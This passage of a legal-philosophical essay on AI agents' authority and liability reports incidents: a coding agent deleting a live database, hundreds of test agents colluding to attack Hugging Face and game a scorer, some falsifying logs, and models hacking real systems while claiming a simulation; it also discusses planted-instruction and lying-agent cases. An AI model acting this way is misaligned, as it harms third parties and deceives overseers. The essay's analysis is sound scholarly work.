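The argument about *lost revenue* is harder to answer. Advertisements pay for much of the web, and an agent doesn't look at them. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law allows ad blockers, and suggest that publishers could license their content or charge agents very small sums. They admit to having no complete economic plan. The comparison with ad blockers also isn't enough to make their case, because the law doesn't generally oblige newspapers to serve readers who use them, and plenty of newspapers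 refuse.

Finally, platforms claim the *freedom to choose whom to deal with*. They own their servers, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that they are proposing to change the law, not claiming that it already imposes such a duty. They add that platforms present themselves as neutral meeting places when someone tries to hold them liable for their users' conduct, so they should also be neutral about how people access them. This is a fair point against a marketplace that hosts thousands of sellers and promotes its own shopping agent, but a weak one against a single furniture shop that prefers to deal with people, since its customers can easily go elsewhere.

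### Two presumptions

Wu's presumption that a provider acting for a user shares the user's right to enter a site applies only to the federal hacking statute, and a platform could rebut it. Part of the argument rests on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the department's policy limited the purpose of his searches, not his entry. Wu sees a ban on a particular tool as a similar limit, since it restricts how an authorized user enters. The analogy is reasonable but not conclusive, because *Van Buren* left open whether such limits could make access unauthorized.

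The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives a different reason for keeping hacking law narrow. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate platforms, for instance to find discrimination in housing advertisements. If a platform's objection were enough to make using such a tool count as hacking, the platform could deter investigations of itself.

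Neither argument would require anyone to do business with an agent. Wu expects platforms to keep enforcing their terms, and notes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon had closed any customer's account for using Perplexity's agent. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature also makes purchases on other retailers' sites. The delegation principle goes further, with a presumption that platforms should not block authorized agents at all, which would need legislation. Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission could already act against platforms that promise access while secretly blocking agents, but they don't think it could create a general right of access. They also point to Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 draft bill on agents' access to platforms.

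Any such law should deal with the risk in case C, which Pattison and colleagues leave out of their list of legitimate grounds. In that case, the agent is honest, properly identified and sent by a real customer, but it still signs something she didn't want. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the same point about current technical protocols, which can show that an agent had technical permission but not what legal authority it acted under. This risk would not justify a ban under the proportionality test, because a milder measure is available. The rental company could let agents compare prices and buy chairs, but ask the user herself to confirm any agreement longer than a month.

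## Acts outside the mandate and approval afterwards

Besides signing a 12-month rental, an AI agent can exceed its instructions by, for example, lying to get a discount, using a password meant for another job, or obeying a stranger's text on a web page. Whether the act counts as the user's depends partly on how the agent went wrong and partly on what the user does after finding out.

### Five ways of going wrong

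The examples in the table come from the order for 40 chairs at no more than £4,000 and from the permit agent, whose user had asked it only to sort her email.

| What went wrong | Example | The user's act under Hobbes's rules? | Within actual authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless act within authority | The agent buys suitable chairs for £3,900 but sends them to her old office | Yes | Yes |
| A misread limit | It takes the £4,000 to exclude tax and pays £4,800 | Unclear | Yes, if the misreading was reasonable |
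| A forbidden means to the assigned end | Case D: it tells the seller that she runs a charity | The order probably is, the lie is not | The order probably is, the lie is not |
| Access used for another purpose | The permit agent spends £60 with her saved card | No | No |
| A planted instruction | Case E: text on a seller's page makes it buy gift cards | No | No |

The user owes the £3,900 for the chairs sent to her old office, because the agent's permission to place the order included filling in the address, even though it did so badly. A careless human agent might have to reimburse his principal for the second delivery, but that would not change what the principal owes the seller.

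Many business sellers quote prices without tax, so an agent could reasonably think the user had done the same. Under the Restatement's test, it would then have actual authority to spend £4,800, even if she meant £4,000 in all. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes doesn't explain whose reading of an unclear commission counts. The modern rule seems better here, since she chose the words and could easily have added "including tax".

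In case D the user wanted 40 chairs for at most £4,000, and the order fits that. But an agent should assume that its principal wants lawful means, so it had no authority to lie. Hobbes attributes a wrong to the author when the author commanded it, and the user did not command the lie. Even if the order is treated separately from the lie, she may lose the bargain. The seller agreed to the discount only because of the lie, and he can usually cancel a sale that a false statement led him to make.

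Hobbes also says that a covenant does not bind a man if his actor made it "against or beside the authority he gave". An agent that paid £4,300 for the chairs would be acting against the user's instruction, while one that renews a parking permit when told to sort email is acting beside it. According to the American Law Institute, an agent must not use the principal's property for his own purposes or a third party's. The permit agent did not break this rule, since the permit was for its user, but it still exceeded its actual authority.

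Case E resembles a common fraud on people. A swindler emails an office assistant in her boss's name and asks her to buy gift cards. She may reasonably believe that the boss wants them, but the Restatement requires a belief that accords with what the principal said or did, and the boss said and did nothing. Hobbes would reach the same result, because a swindler with no right to the boss's money cannot authorize anyone to spend it. A gift-card shop unaware of the fraud might still hold the chair buyer to the purchase through apparent authority, but a seller who had planted the text could not, because he would know that the order did not come from her.

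### The deleted database at PocketOS

Real incidents seldom fit a single row of the table. PocketOS is a startup that provides software to rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the live database the company's customers depended on. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the agent was the programming tool Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and it took nine seconds to erase the data and the backups stored with it.

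The company had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. SmarterX reports that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided on its own to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in a file unrelated to the task. The key was created for a small, specific job but carried powers over the whole account. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered its data.

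Nothing in these accounts suggests that the mandate was at fault, since a routine test job does not call for deleting live customer data. The access was at fault, because the key had excessive powers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed the infrastructure provider, Railway, as well as the agent. But finding a key that could delete the data did not authorize the agent to delete it.

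The agent made at least two separate mistakes. It used the key for a purpose nobody had authorized, and it did not check whether the data was live. If the volume had contained only test data, the deletion might have done no harm, but the agent would still have used the key without permission.

It is harder to tell whether the agent misread its limits or disregarded them. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed despite a rule never to guess, and Landymore notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own words. This explanation is decent evidence that the rule existed but weaker evidence of why the agent broke it, since a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

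### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

The evidence is much better for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models.

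OpenAI had given each agent an exercise: to break into a test program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score without doing the exercise.

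The impossible exercises were a fault in the mandate, and they help to explain why the agents started looking for ways to cheat. But the agents understood what OpenAI wanted. They tried to fake the required method, so they evidently knew that there was one. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they thought this would not help them because they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified weakness. The scorer did not check this, so they could have passed.

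Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignments. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to many of them, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused and called the plan malicious. The main fault was therefore that the agents disregarded their mandate.

Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own exercises but give the others information that would help them cheat on theirs. An agent that does this has stopped pursuing its assigned goal, which is hard to reconcile with the familiar picture of a machine that pursues its goal too literally.

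### Anthropic's models outside their simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. No prompt stated which systems were part of the exercise. In its first report, in July, Anthropic had described the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method.

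The mandate was flawed each time because it was vague about the target and wrong about the surroundings. A landowner might likewise tell a demolition crew to knock down "the empty house on Mill Lane" without mentioning that there are two houses. The crew has authority only while it can reasonably believe it has found the empty one, and it should stop believing that if it sees laundry on the line and a light in the kitchen.

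The models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from there and shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its assumption was wrong, and unreasonable because the model almost never questioned it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

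Claude Mythos 5's conduct comes closer to disregard. It published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, but other copies, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to judge the systems real. In replays, stronger hints that the systems were real did little to change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

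An unnamed research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, though in most replays it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The mandate seems partly at fault in the second case, because the model had no way to give it up.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's confession.

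Stating the scope would have helped Opus 4.7, but perhaps not Mythos 5. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

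Correcting the statement about internet access would not have been enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and it still took a series of actions there that nobody had authorized.

### Does a goal authorize every means to it?

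People have described these incidents in opposite ways. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes the view that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* attributes the attack on Hugging Face to models that "went rogue".

The point about prompting is true, but it shows only that the prompt was a cause of what they did. The resort's housing rule was also a cause of what happened in the shared bedroom, and nobody thinks the rule permitted it. "They only did what they were told" follows from "they would not have done it without the prompt" only if whoever assigns a goal authorizes every means of reaching it.

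Hobbes seems to hold this principle in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, where he writes that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". He uses it to argue that the sovereign may do whatever he thinks necessary for peace and defence. If the principle applied to every errand, however, a commission to obtain 40 chairs would authorize stealing them, and the limits Hobbes puts on an actor's commission would have no effect.

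The principle makes more sense when limited to sovereigns. Hobbes's subjects have given their ruler unlimited authority, and if they disagree with him about the means, no higher judge can settle it. An AI agent's user can settle such a disagreement by answering a question from the agent, and a court can decide later what her instruction meant. She also has no right to use every possible means to furnish an office, so she could not give an agent that right. Anthropic likewise could not have authorized a break-in at another company.

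Implied authority is a more plausible standard, because it covers only means that the task ordinarily needs and the principal would accept. By that standard, the hacking exercises authorized a great deal, because their purpose was to break into systems. But the permission covered only the systems set up for the exercise. Anthropic's models were following their instructions for as long as they could reasonably believe they were still inside the exercise. Most of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face do not have that excuse, because they knew it was out of scope. The PocketOS agent has even less excuse, because its goal did not involve destroying anything.

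Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to get a passing score, so "went rogue" is also misleading if it suggests that the models had acquired aims unrelated to their work. Similarly, a salesman who invents customers to meet his target is still pursuing his employer's goal. But the employer didn't authorize him to invent customers by setting the target, even if it was foolishly high.

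### Making an act one's own afterwards

A principal can *ratify* an unauthorized act by approving it afterwards. The law then treats the act as if the agent had had actual authority when it acted. *Ratification*, by DeMott, who was the Reporter (chief drafter) of the Restatement, describes this approval as a one-sided expression of assent, so the principal needs no agreement from the agent or the third party.

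A £60 renewal that the permit agent's user never asked for can therefore count as her act, but her being pleased about it is not quite enough. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025) requires that someone purported to act on her behalf, and that she learned all the material facts and then approved. She can approve in words or by conduct, for example by voluntarily keeping the benefits. If the council would refund the permit within two weeks and she keeps it, she has probably approved. Keeping it shows very little if no refund is available, because she had no choice.

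The California instruction is easy to apply to an AI agent, which purports to act for its user whenever it fills in a form in her name. The American Law Institute's definition is harder to apply because it requires an act "done by another", and a court that regards the AI agent as a tool could find that no other person acted. The user might still have a contract, because keeping goods and paying for them can amount to accepting the seller's offer. However, that contract would be a new one and would not take effect from the day the agent signed.

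Hobbes has no general rule about later approval, but he comes closest when he says that a ward may become the author of his guardian's acts once he gains or recovers his reason and comes to "judge the same reasonable". Unlike the permit agent, the guardian had authority all along. But if a ward who could authorize nothing at the time can own the act later, an ordinary user presumably can too.

The ward's judgement also differs from ratification. A user may think £300 a month is a reasonable rent for 40 chairs and still not want to rent any. Ratification depends on whether she agrees to be bound, which is the better test when the result is a debt. Hobbes is close to current American law on when the principal must be legally capable. DeMott explains that American, French, Belgian and Dutch law require this only when she approves the act. English and Scots law also require her to have been capable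 when the agent acted, a condition Hobbes's wards could never meet. DeMott considers this extra requirement unwarranted for individuals, because it lets the third party escape a deal he freely made.

### Knowing the facts and taking the whole deal

A principal cannot meaningfully approve her agent's act without knowing what the agent did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Taken literally, this would let a principal approve an act and avoid being bound by it because she hadn't looked into the facts. The Restatement avoids that result by protecting only people who were unaware that they lacked the facts. A court may find that a principal chose to ratify if she knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but approved without doing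 so.

She also has to approve the whole transaction or none of it. Otherwise, as DeMott points out, the third party would be bound by terms he did not agree to. In case D, if the user keeps the discount after learning that the false charity story obtained it, she takes on the legal consequences of the lie. She can avoid this by telling the seller and offering to pay the full price. Dutch law sometimes makes an exception, obliging a third party to accept a partial approval that reduces his losses.

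In France and Belgium, a principal may approve a contract but expressly keep her claims against the agent who exceeded his authority. In American law, approval generally releases the agent from those claims, unless the principal approved only to avoid a greater loss.

California courts have also treated an employer's failure to dismiss an employee for misconduct as possible evidence of ratification, particularly when the employer ignored complaints. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI agents. A user who knows about the charity story and keeps sending the same agent to ask for discounts, without correcting it, will have trouble denying responsibility for its next lie.

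The right to approve later is also worth money. Suppose an agent buys 40 chairs without authority for £4,300. If the price then rises to £5,000, the user can approve the purchase, and if it falls to £3,500, she can disown it. DeMott compares this to holding an option at the other side's expense. An AI agent could place unauthorized orders with twenty sellers in a minute, giving its user twenty such options.

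Countries limit this advantage in different ways and treat silence differently. In the United States, the seller may withdraw before the user approves, but English law does not allow this. In Germany, the seller can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence then count as a refusal. Belgian law sets no time limit but treats a long silence as approval. In South Africa, conduct counts as approval only if it cannot reasonably be interpreted any other way. The German rule seems to suit AI agents best, because a seller's software can easily send the demand and a user who fails to read it is not bound by the contract.

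### A month with the rented chairs

A New York medical practice was in a situation close to case C. It received two copiers and a telephone system under a finance agreement for 63 monthly instalments of $999. Its owner, Natalya Rodionova, said that somebody had forged her signature and she had never seen the agreement. But the practice kept the equipment for seven months and paid seven instalments, on invoices that referred to "your agreement", gave its number and listed the machines. A lower court had thought that a jury should decide whether Rodionova had reason to investigate. Appel (2021), in *GreatAmerica Financial Services Corporation v. Natalya Rodionova Medical Care, P.C.*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of Iowa that the practice had ratified the agreement, whoever had signed it.

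Suppose the rented chairs arrive on Friday and the user assumes that her agent bought them. If she has no reason to think otherwise, using them for a month does not count as approving the rental, because she doesn't know about it. But her card statement shows a charge of £300, which is £7.50 a chair. She was prepared to pay up to £100 a chair, so a reasonable person would wonder why the charge was so low.

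If she looks up the agreement and writes to the rental company the same day, she has probably not ratified it, even if the chairs stay in her office until a van collects them. She may still owe something for the month's use. If she decides instead to keep the chairs until she finds cheaper ones, she has probably ratified all 12 months and owes £3,600, since she can't approve one month and reject the other eleven.

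A month is much shorter than seven, but it may still be too long. Appel cites one decision that six weeks was too long to wait before rejecting goods, and mentions others in which as little as nineteen days was too long. Those decisions concern the separate rules on rejecting goods, but here too she should object as soon as she finds out.

### The log she never reads

Suppose the agent recorded the rental in its log on the day it signed, but the user never opened the log. Two American cases about unlawful telephone marketing and debt collection help show when it matters that she could have known about the rental but did not.

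In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), as summarized by Justia, the owner of a student's loans had hired a servicing company, which had hired debt collectors. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find that the owner had ratified the collectors' calls, though one judge dissented. According to JD Supra, the majority relied on the owner's silence and continued acceptance of the benefits, together with its knowledge of the calls or at least of facts that called for investigation. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company had not ratified an unlawful text message just because it knew that its agent did marketing, according to Manatt's *No Vicarious Liability Without Ratification, Ninth Circuit Rules*. The court did not consider knowledge of "an otherwise commonplace marketing activity" to be a warning sign.

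A user does not approve an agent's acts merely by leaving its log unread. If the agent orders office supplies every week without trouble, the user has no particular reason to read thousands of log entries. After a warning sign, such as a strange charge, a seller's complaint or an email headed "Your 12-month rental agreement", she would have a reason to check, and failing to do so would count against her.

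A user who reads the agent's log may still not learn the facts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the records examined, though apparently only in small tests. A user who approves an act because of a false entry has not approved what really happened.

A service might instead send her a weekly list of the agent's acts, with a button marked "approve all". If she presses it without opening the list, she knows she hasn't read it, so the Restatement's protection for people who don't realize they lack the facts doesn't cover her. But DeMott says that an open-ended approval is ineffective, because the principal has to specify which conduct she accepts. A court could sensibly hold her to the orders for printer paper on the list, but not to a year's furniture rental that appears between them.

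## Who answers for an act that nobody authorized

Some users will refuse to approve what their agent has done, and anyone who lost money because of it will still want compensation. Suppose the only 40 chairs that can arrive by Friday are ones the seller has set aside for a theatre. The user's AI agent finds a staff password in the code of the seller's web page, cancels the theatre's order and buys the chairs at the normal price. The seller has to spend £1,200 to find the theatre other chairs at a day's notice. The user is appalled and sends her chairs back.

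### An act without an owner

Under Hobbes's rules, she is not the author of the cancellation. She asked for chairs, not a break-in, and she could not have authorized one anyway, because she had no right to cancel a stranger's order. The deployer and the developer had no such right either, and neither told the agent to do it. When an actor goes beyond his commission, Hobbes makes the act the actor's alone. With a human assistant, the seller would know whom to sue. With an AI agent, the rule leads to an odd result:

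1. An act belongs to whoever authorized it or, if nobody did, to the actor.
2. Owning an act means bearing the obligations that follow from it.
3. An AI agent cannot bear obligations.
4. So an act that an AI agent does without authority belongs to nobody.

Hobbes could avoid this by denying that the agent is an actor. The cancellation would then be more like a tile falling off a roof, and the seller would need to find out who has to pay for damage done by a thing. On Martell's reading of Hobbes, the agent can bind the user only because she has declared that it will, and her declaration covers only acts within the limits she set. So the same software can be a representative when it buys chairs and a thing, like the tile, when it breaks in.

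### The responsibility gap

Philosophers of technology have reached a similar problem from a different starting point. Andreas Matthias named it the *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To have that control, they must be able to predict what it will do.
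3. Nobody can fully predict a machine that changes its behaviour by learning, not even its maker.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what it does, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, mentions Matthias's further point that such machines learn by making errors. Some mistakes are therefore part of how they normally work and do not show that somebody built them badly.

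In a 2007 article on "killer robots", Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and an autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers did not settle. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine did, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

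Matthias's second premise is doubtful because a person can control something without being able to predict it. A zookeeper cannot predict what a tiger will do next, but she can control it well enough with a fence. Sparrow is right that the officer did not choose the target, but the officer decided to deploy a weapon that would select targets itself.

Better predictions would also not give the cancelled order an owner, because the gap in Hobbes's rules comes from a lack of authority rather than the lack of control behind Matthias's gap. Anyone who had seen how often Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise could have predicted the next one without having authorized it. The user still owns the purchase of her chairs, even though she could not have predicted that they would be grey.

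### Sætra's Hobbesian reply

Sætra, a political scientist, uses Hobbes to argue that the responsibility gap is an illusion. The argument begins with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its makers at DeepMind could not foresee its moves, but Sætra attributes this to the limits of human minds, arguing that a being with much greater mental powers could have worked the moves out from the program and its training.

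Even if that is true, it proves little about responsibility, which depends on what the people involved could have known. The same being could perhaps have predicted that the company driver would go forty miles out of his way to see a friend, but nobody would hold the driver's old instructor responsible for the trip.

Sætra's second point is that unpredictability would not excuse them anyway. A man connects a gun to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute and fires the gun when it picks 1. He points the gun at the street outside his house, and eventually it kills somebody. He tells the police he had no idea when it would shoot, which is obviously no excuse. Sætra thinks the same principle applies to far more complex machines, including a self-driving car that runs over a group of pedestrians while its owner is reading.

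The gun is a convincing example because its owner knew exactly what kind of harm to expect, but not when. He is to blame because he himself aimed a loaded gun at a public street and left it running. The car is a harder case. If it is safer than an ordinary driver, turning it on was not reckless or comparable to setting up the gun. The pedestrians may still deserve compensation, but that needs a different argument.

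In the gun example, the same man built the machine and switched it on. Sætra says that building it would not be a crime but deploying it would be, and elsewhere holds "the developers and/or operators" responsible. In the example of the cancelled order, the seller needs to know whether the developer or the operator is responsible.

Sætra's next argument is about incentives. If makers could escape responsibility by showing that their machines were unpredictable, they would have less reason to make them understandable, and some would falsely claim that a machine was unpredictable. They would also take more risks, because others would bear part of the cost, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. This is a strong argument for making somebody pay, but the incentive comes from having to pay, so it would be just as strong if the law did not treat the act as the developer's but still made the developer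 pay.

Finally, Sætra treats attribution as a political decision. A state could create "limited liability machines", much as it created limited companies, if it thought the benefits were worth the moral hazard. This follows Hobbes, who held that a bridge could have a representative only under a state's laws. But if attribution is a choice, Sætra cannot also say that the makers owned the act all along and that complexity had hidden this fact.

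Treating an agent's acts as the developer's would also create a problem. Sætra says that AlphaGo's programmers beat Lee Sedol, just as a weak man in a powerful mechanical suit could beat the world's strongest man. By that reasoning, the developer of a shopping agent has bought every chair the agent ordered, and no seller could collect from a user. Sætra avoids this by allowing that a machine may represent somebody, but then whom it represents depends on who authorized it, and nobody authorized the break-in. The reply gives good reasons to make companies pay for what their agents do, but it doesn't show that those acts count as the companies' own.

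### Four ways to make somebody pay

The law has long made people pay for harm they did not do themselves. The table shows the main ways the seller who lost £1,200 could try to recover the money.

| Route | What he must show | Who might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | An employee did wrong in the course of employment | The employer and, by analogy, the deployer or a business that uses the agent |
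| Negligence | Somebody's lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable loss | The user, deployer or developer |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The developer and perhaps the deployer |
| Strict liability | An activity or thing covered by the rule caused the harm | Whoever the rule names |

An employer can be liable even for something he told the employee not to do. The exception is a frolic, where the employee is pursuing his own ends instead of the employer's, as the driver was when he went to see his friend. Cancelling the theatre's order was not a frolic, because the agent was trying to get the user her chairs. Few acts of an AI agent would be frolics, since it has no personal life. Perhaps the best candidate is what the OpenAI agents did when they gave up on their own exercises to help the others cheat.

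But courts could not simply apply this rule to software, because it attributes the employee's liability to the employer, and an AI agent has no liability to attribute. A court or legislature would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable, and decide who resembles the employer. Someone who hires a removal firm for a day is generally not liable if its driver hits a parked car. The user who wanted chairs is in much the same position, and the deployer is like the removal firm. A company that uses AI agents to do its own office work every day looks more like an employer.

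*Negligence* requires that the defendant was personally at fault. California's general rule holds people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of an AI bill. The user might be careless if she knew her agent had used other people's passwords before and let it continue. The deployer might be careless if it removed a step that asked for confirmation. Qu and colleagues found that the same model overstepped far less often in a program that stops to ask, so a seller could argue that a practical precaution was available. The developer might be careless if it released the model unchanged after its own tests had shown the model breaking into websites.

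Unpredictability is a weak defence here because the defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. A café owner who leaves a wet floor without a sign can be liable without knowing who will slip. But if the user and both companies took reasonable care, the seller gets nothing from any of them. His loss is also purely financial, since nobody injured him or damaged his goods. Courts in England and many American states are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for such losses, whether or not AI is involved, especially against a company the claimant never dealt with.

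*Product liability* usually has a similar limit, since it mainly covers injury and property damage, and most of the harm a shopping agent can do to a stranger is financial. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, expressly classifies it as one. The victim still has to prove a defect. A common American test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, and an agent that oversteps once in ten thousand errands might pass if nobody knows how to build a better one.

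Under *strict liability*, even someone who took every reasonable precaution has to pay. The traditional examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Sætra wants strict rules for AI too, and accepts that they will make developers more cautious. Florida has pleaded both negligence and strict liability against OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, that suit concerns ChatGPT's dangers to the public, not agents that exceed their instructions.

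A strict rule has to specify who pays, because the user, the deployer and the developer all helped cause the cancellation. The deployer seems the best first choice. It picked the model, decided what the agent could do on other people's websites, and hears complaints from all its customers. It can spread £1,200 across thousands of subscriptions and recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. The user can do little of this, though she should pay if she told the agent to get the chairs by any means necessary. The main weakness of choosing the deployer is that a small one may go bankrupt.

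### Sureties and insurers

Hobbes's rule about sureties suggests one way to deal with a bankrupt deployer. If a merchant fails to pay a £500 debt when it is due, his surety owes it instead. The surety never told the merchant to borrow and may not know how he spent the money, but he owes the debt because he promised in advance to cover it.

The condition would have to change for an AI agent, because the agent has no money and a surety who pays whenever it fails to pay would always have to pay. A bank could instead promise sellers that if an agent from a certain service causes a loss and neither the user nor the service pays within 30 days, the bank will pay up to £10,000. The seller could then recover his £1,200 without proving that anyone was careless. The rental company in case C might also accept such a guarantee instead of arguing about apparent authority.

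Brensing (2026) proposes a related plan in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*. An AI system would operate through its own company, and a holding company under human control would bear the ultimate liability. Brensing objects to making developers or owners answer for highly autonomous systems because their responsibility would be merely formal, detached from the decisions themselves. But a surety's responsibility is formal in the same way, and creditors have long found it useful.

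Ordinary liability insurance would not be enough, because the insurer pays only what the insured person owes. If no law makes the user or either company liable for the cancelled order, the insurer owes nothing. A guarantee creates an obligation to compensate and also provides the money. A law can combine insurance with a guarantee, as Britain's 2018 statute on automated vehicles does. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then claim from whoever was at fault.

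Insurance could also reduce the moral hazard that worries Sætra, provided that premiums reflect the risk. Suppose a service handles 100,000 orders a month, one order in 2,000 causes a loss to a stranger, and the average loss is £400. The expected cost is £20,000 a month. If asking users to confirm unusual steps cut the rate to one in 10,000, the expected cost would fall to £4,000. With premiums set accordingly, the service could save up to £16,000 a month by asking, and the insurer would not need to decide whose act each order was.

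Average losses are a less reliable guide for AI agents than for drivers, whose accidents are mostly independent. A text that makes one agent misbehave may work on every agent that runs the same model, so it could cause many losses at once. Ten thousand losses of £400 come to £4 million, which a small insurer might not have. Insurers would probably want a cap on what they pay, and somebody else would then have to bear the losses above it.

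A bank acting as surety can promise in advance to take over a debt, but if the cancellation was a crime, that promise cannot transfer the guilt to the bank.

### What California's AI law rules out

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, enacted by Assembly Bill 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

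Baker Botts's description of the ban as "narrow but targeted" is more accurate than its sponsor's description, "a simple but powerful guardrail," in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The statute does not create a new duty to pay, so the seller would still have to prove negligence or use one of the other routes. It covers users, deployers and developers but does not assign responsibility among them. According to the legal database AGORA, defendants can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so each of the three could blame the other two.

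Defendants may also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The developer therefore cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but can apparently argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is Matthias's argument in legal form. The developer would have to support that argument with evidence, such as its test results, instead of blaming the software. A developer whose tests had shown the same behaviour would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

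### California against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that his office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that the community shares.

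Neither claim requires the attack to be OpenAI's act. Bonta accuses the company of things it did itself, such as developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, it is good evidence that OpenAI misled the public. Only the incidents that happened before the July attack would help show that the attack was foreseeable.

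OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is reasonable to object to being singled out, but this reply could weaken any argument that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem, because a well-known problem is easier to foresee.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The court might count far more violations if it included misleading statements to customers, but the orders would probably still matter most. Civil penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

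OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user at once. A win for California would not settle which of the three should pay when they are different parties, as they are for the seller.

### Tools that nobody told to do it

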